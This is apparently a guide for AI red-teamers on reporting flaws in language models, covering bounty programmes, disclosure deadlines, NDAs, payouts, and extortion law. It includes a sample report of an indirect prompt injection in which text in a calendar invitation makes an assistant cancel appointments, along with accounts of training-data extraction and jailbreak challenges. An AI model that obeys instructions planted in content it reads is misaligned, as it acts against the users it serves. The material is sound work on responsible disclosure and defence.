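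According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems. curl still welcomes valid reports but no longer pays for them. Stenberg thinks AI-assisted reports can be useful. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knows of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections.

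GitHub also welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has checked and reproduced the result. It wants a short summary, clear steps with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. If a report says a flaw "could lead to" something but doesn't show that it does, GitHub considers it incomplete. Long background sections and AI-written filler bury the finding, which slows its staff down. Anthropic similarly requires a working demonstration, and closes theoretical reports and false positives from scanners or AI.

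GitHub (2026) tightened its public bounty in July. Newcomers get up to four submissions until they have built a good enough record on HackerOne, while the best reporters can qualify for an invitation-only programme with faster replies. Four submissions is a reasonable limit for someone who knows the rules, but an AI researcher who has never filed a security report could use the first two on jailbreaks that GitHub doesn't accept. She should read the list of exclusions first, then start with her clearest finding.

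GitHub's exclusions include prompt injections in content that users chose to give an AI tool, such as a stranger's code that they asked it to analyse. GitHub holds users responsible for these, which is debatable because people use such tools partly to find out whether something is safe. But the victim of a malicious calendar invitation doesn't choose to receive it, so if the student reports to a company with a similar rule, she should say early on that the victim did nothing.

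### A one-page report

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report and expects the type, severity, location and technical details, steps to reproduce it, proof, likely impact, any suggested fix and any plans to publish. This fits on a page if the logs go in an attachment. Here is what the student might send, with an invented product name and dates, and with the wording of the invitation in a separate encrypted file:

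> **Text in a calendar invitation can make the assistant cancel other appointments**
>
> **Summary:** A sentence planted in a calendar invitation made the assistant cancel an unrelated appointment in 11 of 40 trials. The user did not open or accept the invitation. Without the sentence, the assistant cancelled nothing in 40 trials.
>
> **Affected versions:** Calendar Assistant 4.2 on the web, with default settings, on 3 and 4 March 2026. I have not tested the phone app or earlier versions.
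>
> **Steps to reproduce:** Create two accounts and add an appointment called "Lunch" to the second. Send the attached invitation from the first account. Wait two minutes, then check whether "Lunch" is still there. Restore the calendar and clear the assistant's memory before each new trial.
>
> **Reproduction rate:** 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 43%). I set the number of trials in advance and counted a success only when "Lunch" disappeared. The attached logs cover all 80 trials.
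>
> **Consequence:** Anyone who knows a user's email address could make that user miss appointments. I would rate the severity as low to moderate, because the user can see the cancellation and undo it.
>
> **Limits:** I used one wording, in English, on two test accounts. The assistant can also send email, but I did not test whether an invitation can make it do so.
>
> **Suggested remedy:** The assistant could ask the user to confirm before it changes an appointment because of text in an invitation.
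>
> **Publication plans:** I have not told anyone else. I would like to publish an account without the wording of the invitation and am happy to discuss a date.
>
> **My interests:** I am a doctoral student and may use this in my thesis. Please consider it for your bug bounty, though the report does not depend on payment. I have no clients and do not work for a competitor.

The limits may be the most useful part for the engineers. The student mentions that the assistant can send email, which tells them what to test next without claiming a result she doesn't have. If they find that an invitation can also trigger an email, they can raise the severity themselves. Some reports are really sales pitches, so the triage staff may already wonder whether hers is one, and she answers that in three sentences about her interests. If she hoped to sell the company a testing contract, she should say so there.

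Her opening names the cause, the effect and the rate, which is enough for someone in triage to send the report to the calendar team. If she had opened with "I have discovered a critical zero-click exploit that gives hackers total control over your users' lives", someone who had read twenty such sentences that morning might well have closed the report before reaching the evidence. The only defensible term in that sentence is "zero-click", which means an attack that needs no action from the victim. She has shown control over one appointment, about a quarter of the time, on her own accounts.

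## Deadlines, confidentiality agreements and publication

The student sends her report on Tuesday, 10 March 2026. The developer asks her to keep it private for ninety days and she agrees, which sets a publication date of 8 June. She should also propose earlier deadlines, because a developer that faces only a final deadline can ignore a report for eleven weeks and then ask for more time.

### A timeline for one report

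| Date | Step | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | The developer acknowledges the report | Resend it by another route, and ask CERT/CC for help if there is still no answer by 25 March |
| 24 March | Engineers reproduce the hijacking or explain what they need | Offer a call and fresh logs, and check whether the model version has changed |
| 8 May | The developer releases a fix | Ask for a new date and a temporary measure, such as a confirmation step before cancellations |
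| 15 May | The student repeats her trials and sends the results | Ask whether the fix has reached her accounts, then test again |
| 8 June | She publishes | Agree to one short extension if the developer is making progress |

The date for the acknowledgement comes from Anthropic's policy, in which the company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. The date for contacting CERT/CC comes from *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the rules Anthropic follows when it finds flaws in other people's software. Anthropic aims to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. It may give a vendor 14 more days if the vendor is working on a fix, and the student could offer the same extension, to 22 June. The dates in between are only reasonable guesses. A developer that has to retrain a model will need longer than one that can adjust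 a filter.

The researcher should send written reminders that mention the publication date but not the bounty. A message that links publication to the bounty could look like extortion, and she could then lose the protection of a safe harbour.

A developer may also reply promptly that the finding is out of scope. On 5 December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, told OpenAI about a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on describing pictures. OpenAI answered the same day that its bounty didn't cover such flaws but that it would pass the report to the right team. The next day the Initiative told OpenAI that it was publishing an advisory, which left that team very little time to act. A bounty programme's rejection only means that the company won't pay, so a tester should still ask whether anyone plans a fix before she lifts the embargo.

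### Where the ninety days come from

When Project Zero, a Google team, began looking for flaws in widely used software in 2014, some vendors took more than six months to fix what it found. The team set a 90-day deadline, and vendors were meeting it for 97.7% of flaws by the time the team revised its policy for 2020, according to Dark Reading's *Google's Project Zero Policy Change Mandates 90-Day Disclosure*. The deadline gave vendors a clear reason to hurry, though other things may have sped them up too.

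Vendors didn't welcome the deadline. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that on 11 January 2015 Project Zero published a second unpatched Microsoft flaw. It did the same to Apple within two weeks. The next month Google (2015) extended the deadline to flaws found by the rest of the company. It called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", noting that the Zero Day Initiative allowed 120, and argued that skilled attackers often know about a serious flaw before its finder reports it.

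Project Zero's current rule gives users some time to install a fix. If a vendor releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes them at the 90-day deadline (Project Zero, 2019). For flaws already under attack, the *90+30 policy* sets a shorter deadline, with a grace period of only three days. The team and the vendor can also agree to publish sooner.

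Ninety days was a compromise for ordinary software, which Google defended as suited to the industry at the time, but it may not last. Anthropic's existing limit is also 90 days, and it expects AI tools to find flaws faster and more cheaply. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and 45 days otherwise, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

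### Two early uses with language models

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could get ChatGPT to reveal text from its training data. The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates. One member noticed odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper, and on 31 July the team realised that the model was repeating training data. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November.

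The researchers counted the period from the date of their report, so the developer got the full period. They might have done better to send a short warning on 31 July and the draft later, because the leaked text sometimes included real contact details. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied, although the attack on ChatGPT hadn't worked on any other production model they tried.

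They note in their post that OpenAI could block this attack fairly easily, but the model would still have memorised its training data. The block may also have missed some services. When The Decoder published *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, its reporter could still get stray text from the same model through Microsoft's cloud, but not through OpenAI's own service. The reporter couldn't confirm that the text was training data. A tester who checks a fix should therefore try a few variations of the attack and every service she has permission to test.

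Several of the same researchers followed a more cautious procedure the next year. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of some of OpenAI's models. According to their blog post of the same title, they had known the basic method since 2020 but saw a practical use for it only in October 2023. They built a demonstration in November and sent notices in December. Google changed its service after 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out.

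The team got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. It notified every service it knew to be vulnerable and several that weren't vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work on them.

Carlini and colleagues also published only part of what they found. They gave the sizes of three older models that OpenAI had retired, but withheld the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that the withheld figures were right, so readers could trust the result without seeing it. For the newer models, the team estimated the cost of extracting the whole layer but didn't extract it. They defended publishing the method by arguing that attackers could find it anyway, and another group had independently discovered the same vulnerability.

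A doctoral student will find some of this hard to copy. Nine of the fourteen researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they knew whom to contact. She can still ask for permission, count the deadline from the date of her report, delete what she no longer needs and offer to leave out a damaging detail.

### Transluce's policy of August 2026

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has adapted these customs to findings that don't resemble software bugs. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, must meaningfully help malicious people cause near-term harm, and must have a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. This class covers ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such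 as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with a model's conduct are behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception and bad responses to users in mental distress.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is already on the market, Transluce generally won't wait more than 60 days to publish unless both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort at a fix. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. The student's finding would probably count as a security vulnerability, and under a 60-day limit she could have published on 9 May, the day after the fix.

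For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, an embargo would mostly help the developer, because an attacker gains little from reading about the flaw, while customers could switch to a better product.

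On a strict reading of the definition, a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix isn't a security vulnerability, so the usual promise of advance notice doesn't cover it, however severe the flaw. Transluce can still keep the details private under its exceptions, but it would be simpler to use severity alone to decide who is told first.

The first exception lets Transluce withhold dangerous information, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It applies especially to open-weight models, and Transluce may give the developer details that it keeps from the public. Another exception lets Transluce hold back some of the prompts that caused failures and use them to check the developer's fix. If Transluce published every such prompt, a developer could block those prompts and appear to have solved the problem. Transluce may also remove personal information.

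Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to adopt such a policy, but the people at risk from a dangerous jailbreak are mostly not the ones who decide the developer's policy. Transluce would do better to use this exception only for findings that are safe to publish immediately.

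Binding contracts are the broadest exception. If Transluce gets special access under an NDA, the agreement can override the 60-day limit, and Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as it can. Readers could judge how often this happens if Transluce listed the evaluations it did under such terms. Transluce also aims for the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators.

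### What the bounty agreements forbid

Developers' terms vary more by programme than by company.

| Programme | NDA | What a tester may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty, mainly for biology | Yes | That the programme exists and that she takes part |
| Anthropic's general policy and public security bounty | No | The vulnerability, after written confirmation from Anthropic |
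| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | No | The jailbreak, after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI's private biology campaigns | Yes | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications |

The NDA for Anthropic's model-safety bounty bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company expressly consents. It also covers the test questions, the classifiers, the models and the names of other participants. Anthropic may use and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

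Anthropic's general policy is much more open, but neither it nor the terms of the company's public security bounty limit how long a researcher must wait for written confirmation. Anthropic could fix this by promising outsiders a deadline like the ones it sets for other companies.

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) all contain the same sentence about confidentiality. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it kept the NDA requirement. Because the earlier terms cover communications, a participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected her jailbreak couldn't publish OpenAI's reply. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, OpenAI publishes entries in the public CVE list and says it wants to credit the outsiders who report them.

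Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it, and close variants may work for longer. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous no matter what the developer fixes. Leaked test questions would show the public which facts the developer worries about most, and details of the classifiers would help people evade them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm, but they think the present agreements protect developers' reputations more than public safety. If testers can't mention jailbreaks that a developer has already fixed, the public can't find out how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. The terms may also put off good testers. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some jailbreakers post their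 findings on X instead, and users of the technology forum Hacker News criticised the GPT-5.5 campaign for silencing participants.

Forum comments don't show how many capable testers stay away. But the critics are right about resolved findings, because an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that a developer has already blocked a jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exemptions for reports to governments and other affected developers. A clause along these lines could say:

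> The tester will keep the test questions, working prompts, harmful outputs and non-public details of the safeguards confidential indefinitely. Once the developer has fixed the problem, or 90 days after her report, whichever comes first, she may publish the existence, general type and severity of a finding, the affected product, and the dates of the report and any fix. She will send the developer a draft ten days before publication. The developer may require her to remove only the confidential material listed above. Nothing here prevents her from privately reporting the full finding, at any time, to a responsible government body or to another developer whose system it affects.

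Announcing an unfixed jailbreak does invite people to look for it, and a developer might object for that reason. But people already look for jailbreaks in every major model, and a general description wouldn't save them much work. The two sides could also disagree about whether a description is general enough, so the agreement should name an outside expert to decide. A researcher who has already signed a broader NDA is bound by it and should ask for written permission to publish. Before signing one, she should ask whether it covers jailbreaks she has already found, and she should check the publication rights in any paid testing contract with similar care.

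Anthropic has loosened confidentiality rules before. Quartz (2026) reports that in May the company changed the terms of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model for cybersecurity. Participants previously had to keep their findings inside the project, but may now share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. This was probably easier to concede than a similar change to the model-safety bounty would be, because flaws in other people's software don't embarrass Anthropic.

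### Google's automatic publication

Google will automatically publish reports that researchers submit to its main bounty on or after 1 December 2026 if the reward is $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after issuing the reward and telling the researcher. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt. Google's programmes for Chrome and ChromeOS already publish all reported vulnerabilities after a suitable delay.

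Researchers can stay anonymous, and they can propose edits before publication. They should use the waiting period to check for access tokens, account names and other people's details.

Google says the published reports will help researchers and AI agents learn what a valid finding looks like. They will also let outsiders see how Google judged its most valuable reports. But the policy puts no pressure on Google to fix anything, because the 30 days start only after a fix. It will also reveal little about jailbreaks, which Google's bounty excludes.

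### When the timetable doesn't fit

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, which never properly answered. He and Gleave described the episode publicly in August 2026. They named the company and the kind of harm but withheld the technique, which is a good model for publishing an ignored finding.

The company had acted on another outside report only two months before his. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel flaw, meaning one that leaks information indirectly, which the researchers reported to 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers published in November anyway.

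Microsoft's security response centre had helped with those notifications, whereas Barton-Cooper used a general safety address. The different routes may explain the different results, although xAI may also take security flaws more seriously than jailbreaks. If a tester with a similarly dangerous jailbreak gets no human reply within two weeks, she should also contact the company's security team, CERT/CC and a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. At the deadline, she can publish the date of her report and say that the company hasn't replied, but she should keep the technique private however rude the company has been.

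If nobody can fix a flaw, the tester and the developer should agree on a date for protective measures instead of a fix. Such measures can often reduce the risk. OpenAI and Google responded to Carlini and colleagues by limiting how customers could combine two features, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. A developer can likewise remove an agent's access to email while looking for a better solution. Once those measures are in place, or the date has passed, users need to know about the remaining risk so that they can decide what to trust the system with.

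A long embargo achieves little for an open-weight model. If a finding would mainly help users protect themselves, the tester can give the developer and the main hosting sites a week or two to prepare a notice, then publish. She should permanently withhold a finding that would mainly help someone build a weapon, because the method will be no safer to publish after ninety days.

A finding can also become public before the embargo ends. In early August 2023 several people independently discovered the behaviour behind Nasr and colleagues' attack, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they hadn't realised that the output was training data. Nasr and colleagues still gave OpenAI its full 90 days, which made sense because the most damaging part wasn't yet public.

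A tester who sees her finding online should send the developer the link that day and ask to publish sooner. If the public version is complete, secrecy protects little, and users may need advice immediately. If it lacks the step that makes the attack work, she shouldn't supply that step in a reply. She also shouldn't assume that a leak releases her from an NDA, because that depends on the agreement's wording.

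### What to publish and what to keep private

Before a fix, a tester can usually publish general advice that doesn't reveal the finding, such as a warning against letting an assistant act on email from strangers. She should check the programme's rules before saying more, since Anthropic's confidentiality condition covers even the existence of a vulnerability. A teaser such as "I've broken this assistant, details in June" is a bad idea even where the rules allow it, because it shows attackers where to look without helping users protect themselves.

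After a fix, or at the deadline, the researcher can usually publish the affected versions, the success rate and number of trials, the severity, the dates and the developer's response. She should also state which problems the fix doesn't solve. She can include exact instructions, which are useful to other engineers, if the fix is complete and the flaw wasn't very dangerous. Otherwise, she can show the full evidence to a reviewer whom both sides trust and publish a cryptographic hash of the file.

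Harmful outputs, working jailbreaks for dangerous subjects, passwords and other people's data should stay private even after a fix. A bounty's test questions should also stay private because the developer may want to use them again.

When the student repeats her forty trials in May, two invitations still work, down from 11 before the fix. Her article on 8 June reports both results and advises readers to make the assistant ask before it changes their calendars. She leaves out the sentence she planted in the invitations, because an attacker who sent it to a thousand people might still cancel events for a few dozen of them.

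## What bounties pay for a single finding

The developer pays the student $1,500 for her report. She couldn't have worked out that figure in advance, because developers usually advertise a range or a maximum and set the amount after reading the report.

### How a programme sets the amount

A report is eligible only if the programme covers both the product and the kind of flaw. It also has to be new. If someone else had reported the invitation trick on 9 March, the day before the student did, she might have earned nothing. But Anthropic pays for the first fully reproducible report, so if the earlier report had contained only a screenshot, she could still have been paid because she had logged forty trials.

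The price then depends mostly on severity. Under the rules OpenAI posted on Bugcrowd before it raised its rewards in November 2026, staff start from the platform's standard ratings but may change a rating or reward at OpenAI's "sole discretion". OpenAI promises a detailed explanation if it downgrades a finding. Jailbreaks and findings in the lowest category, "informational", earn no money. In "very limited cases", however, OpenAI may reward an academic paper on model safety or on the disclosure of training data or model weights.

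Payouts depend even more on the company's discretion in model-safety programmes. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A tester therefore can't tell in advance whether her jailbreak will earn the maximum or a tenth of it.

### Current amounts

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical security flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. The highest rewards for model safety are for biology jailbreaks, and in July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal one to $50,000. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents, pays its maximum of $7,500 only for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek.

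| Type of finding | Programme | Advertised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | OpenAI's security bounty | Up to $30,000 if critical, or $100,000 if exceptional, before bonuses |
| Model safety | OpenAI's private biology programme | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller awards possible for partial success |
| Model safety | Anthropic's private programme | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
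| Model safety | OpenAI's safety bounty | Up to $7,500 |
| Model safety | Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Nothing |

The last row is easy to get wrong. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish blog El lado del mal, calls the Fable 5 programme a bug bounty, so readers might reasonably expect to be paid.

Programmes also differ in how many people can win. Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak, so two testers with different techniques could both be paid. OpenAI's April 2026 terms for GPT-5.5 offered the full reward, then $25,000, only for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions. Anyone who came second could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

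### OpenAI's $171,925 example

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws to more than four times their previous level, on average. It also added several bonuses that multiply the base reward.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the example of an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT with a base reward of $100,000. The flaw is in a recent feature, which multiplies the reward by 1.30, and the report is of high quality, which multiplies it by 1.15. The researcher is also in the top loyalty tier. The article gives no factor for that, but the total implies another 1.15:

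$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* also reports that the reward for taking over someone's ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 multiplied by the same three factors, which supports this reading.

Both sums are illustrations. According to Clubic, OpenAI told researchers that it had not actually paid the $171,925. Assuming the lowest tier carries no bonus, a newcomer who reported the same exceptional flaw would get $149,500, or $115,000 if the feature was old.

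The quality bonus is worth working for when the base reward is large. If a researcher needs ten more hours to make her demonstration reliable, the extra 15% on a $30,000 finding comes to $4,500, or $450 an hour. On a $1,000 finding, it comes to $15 an hour, and someone else may report the flaw while she is working.

Before the increase, OpenAI paid $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private ChatGPT conversations. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) says the security firm Parameter reported it on 18 October. If a ChatGPT user opened a shared link, an attacker could read the user's private chats and act from the account. OpenAI reproduced the problem, raised its priority and blocked the attack by 26 October. Simon Willison thought the payment might be low given the flaw's potential reach. Punto Informatico gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as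 an example of an exceptional finding, worth up to $100,000 even under the old terms.

Parameter may get more. OpenAI promised to make up the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement if the new ranges would have paid more, and Parameter filed its report only 15 days before the announcement.

Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI* reports that the other payment, $6,500, went to Hacktron AI, whose researchers combined two flaws to get into the ChatGPT accounts of some OpenAI employees. The amount was the top of the ordinary range OpenAI then advertised on Bugcrowd.

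### Anthropic's February 2025 challenge

The average payment to winners overstates what testers earn on average, because it leaves out everyone who found nothing. For a public challenge that Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the number of participants and an estimate of their hours as well as the prizes.

Participants tried to get a version of Claude, guarded by new classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money until two days in, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight until the sixth day. Four entrants did in the end, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. Anthropic awarded both prizes and also paid the other two entrants, for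 a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the winners as four teams, one of which was a pair.

Anthropic reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The $55,000 in prizes averages about $15 an hour, but four entrants won all of it, an average of $13,750 each, and the other 335 got nothing.

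The $15 figure covers only the 339 people who passed at least one question. Counting everyone who tried, 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours on the challenge, so the average was at most $5.50 an hour. Many of them were probably just curious, but a tester deciding whether to enter doesn't yet know if she will pass any questions.

Anthropic's first programme for these classifiers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months without finding one.

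Grading errors are another risk when an automated grader decides who advances. In the February challenge, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Most of the people affected ran it again. Anthropic later found that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short of the end.

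### Working out an expected reward

Before starting, a tester can estimate what a bounty is worth to her:

expected reward = chance of finding something × chance that it is new × chance that the programme accepts it × average award

Suppose she thinks 80 hours of work would give her a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak worth $35,000. If she ignores duplicates and rejection, her expected reward is $3,500, or about $44 an hour. The table adds less favorable assumptions one at a time. All the inputs are invented.

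| Assumption added | Expected reward | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the full $35,000 | $3,500 | $44 |
| 30% of successful jailbreaks turn out to be duplicates | $2,450 | $31 |
| The programme rejects a quarter of the rest | $1,838 | $23 |
| The average award is $20,000 instead of the maximum | $1,050 | $13 |

The chance of finding anything matters most, and 10% is generous. In the February challenge, only one of the 339 participants, or 0.3%, had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered clearly universal. Participants also had advantages that testers of a live product may not get, such as instant grading and classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. At a 1% chance, the expected payout in even the first row of the table falls to $350, or about $4 an hour. An experienced jailbreaker can justify a higher estimate, preferably from her own record, including failed attempts.

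How long she can go without a payment also matters. On the assumptions in the last row, each 80-hour attempt has about a 5% chance of paying anything. After ten attempts, or about five months of full-time work, she would have a 58% chance of having earned nothing.

Testers find the easiest flaws quickly, so a report on a feature released this week is less likely to be a duplicate than a report on one that thousands of people have already examined. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported that researchers had found 14 flaws within a day of the bounty's launch.

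### Selling a finding to a third party

A few organisations, including Mozilla's 0DIN, buy findings about other companies' models. 0DIN's terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, offer discretionary awards of $500 to $15,000, depending on the finding's impact, the quality of the report and when the researcher submits it.

0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading material in the data a model uses or produces, and $2,500 for escaping from the sandbox in which a model runs code. Getting past a model's safety guardrails earns only $500 to $1,000. Someone with a universal biology jailbreak that qualifies for OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme would therefore do better to submit it there. 0DIN makes more sense for a jailbreak that no developer will pay for.

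Before selling a finding to any third party, a tester should get written answers about who will see it, whether the buyer will tell the developer and how soon, and whether she may still report it herself. A buyer that refuses to answer may be supplying attackers. A tester also can't sell a finding that she has agreed to keep confidential under a developer's NDA.

### Bounties as income, credential and introduction

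Few people could live on AI bounties. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about 12 a month, shared among researchers worldwide. The new rates raise the reward for each success but not how often researchers succeed. Bounties work better as occasional extra money for someone who would be testing anyway. The student wanted a thesis chapter, so her $1,500 is a bonus.

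A bounty is a better credential than a course certificate because a company with no reason to flatter the tester checked her work and paid for it. How much she can say about it varies by programme. Anthropic published the names of the February winners, including Valen Tagliabue, the first person to clear all eight levels. Participants in its private programme may say only that they take part, so a future client can tell that Anthropic selected them but not whether they found anything.

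Taking part in one bounty programme leads to work in others. Anthropic (2025) started an invitation-only programme in spring 2025 with researchers from the previous year's programme, then moved the participants into the next one when it ended. OpenAI's loyalty tiers reward a good record more directly.

There is much less public evidence that bounties lead to jobs or testing contracts. Developers also work with specialist firms outside their bounty programmes. Anthropic had Haize Labs and Gray Swan test other prototypes of its classifiers, and OpenAI announced a security project with the start-up Cathedral Systems alongside its new rewards. A tester who wants that kind of work has little reason to wait for a bounty team to offer it.

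### The complaint about cheap labour and silence

Bounties let developers buy skilled work cheaply. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours spent on the February challenge would have cost $370,000, but Anthropic paid $55,000. Anthropic also benefits from failed attempts. It cited the thousands of hours in which nobody found a universal jailbreak as evidence that its classifiers were robust. A bounty that pays only for successful attacks gives nothing to the people who produced that evidence.

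The best defense of bounties is that they can pay for results regardless of who produced them. A teenager in Lagos who finds a critical flaw in ChatGPT can earn the same base reward as a consultancy in San Francisco, without knowing anyone at OpenAI. An hourly contract would be fairer to people who find nothing, but the teenager would be unlikely to get one. Nobody has to take part, and some people enjoy the puzzle.

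This reply works well for open programmes, but the largest model-safety rewards are in private ones. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their affiliation and experience, and Anthropic's 2025 programme sought experienced red-teamers or people who had already shown they could find jailbreaks. Some vetting is sensible when the subject is biological weapons, and Anthropic says that limiting the number of testers lets it give timely feedback. But once a developer has chosen its testers, it could easily pay each of them a modest fixed fee for a well-documented attempt, in addition to any bounty.

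The complaint about silence is harder to answer, because testers in Anthropic's private programme are still bound by the NDA even if their jailbreak scores too low on the internal rubric to earn a bounty.

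## Approaching a company that could become a customer

The scheduling firm contacted the student after reading her article, so she never had to make a sales pitch. By then, the developer had fixed most of the problem and she had published everything she meant to. Most people who want paid testing work have to contact a company first, and their best evidence of skill is often a flaw they found in that company's product.

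A company that gets such an email learns that a stranger knows something damaging about it and sells help with that kind of problem. Even if the tester doesn't intend to punish a refusal, the company's lawyer has to wonder what she will do if it says no. A tester can therefore put pressure on a company without meaning to, however politely she writes.

### Where selling ends and extortion begins

Reporting a flaw, charging for security work and publishing a true finding are each usually lawful. But it can be a crime to tell a company that you'll publish unless it pays you.

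The US federal offence that fits best is 18 U.S.C. § 875(d). A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant sent a message across a state or national border, that it contained a threat to injure someone's property or reputation, and that she meant to extort money or something else of value, such as a testing contract. The maximum sentence is two years. It is longer under other statutes, including the Hobbs Act, which covers obtaining property through the wrongful use of fear, and an extortion clause in the CFAA.

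In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a federal appeals court added that the threat must be wrongful, and that a threat is wrongful when the person making it has no plausible claim to the money. The court's example of a lawful threat was a country club that warns members it will publish their names unless they pay the fees they owe. A company, by contrast, owes nothing to a tester it never hired, even if her finding is true.

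In England the offence is blackmail, which section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines as making an unwarranted demand with menaces, either for gain or to cause someone a loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Menaces include threats of anything unpleasant enough to influence an ordinary person. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that she has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. An honest but naive tester might therefore have a defence based on her beliefs, though a jury may doubt her if she had read a disclosure policy that forbade what she did. English courts have also found that hints and circumstances can amount to a demand, so leaving out the word "unless" offers little protection.

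A tester who sets a ninety-day disclosure deadline is threatening to publish, but she is asking for a fix that earns her no money. Before sending any message, she should check whether a reasonable reader might think the company has to hire her to avoid harm. If so, she should rewrite the message.

Anthropic's rule is stricter than the criminal law. To qualify for its safe harbour, reports "must be unconditional and may not involve extortion or threats", and researchers may not require payment as a condition of disclosure. A researcher who withholds the details until Anthropic pays her breaks the rule even if she threatens nothing, but she can send everything and then ask whether the report qualifies for a bounty.

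### Four ways to combine a report with an offer

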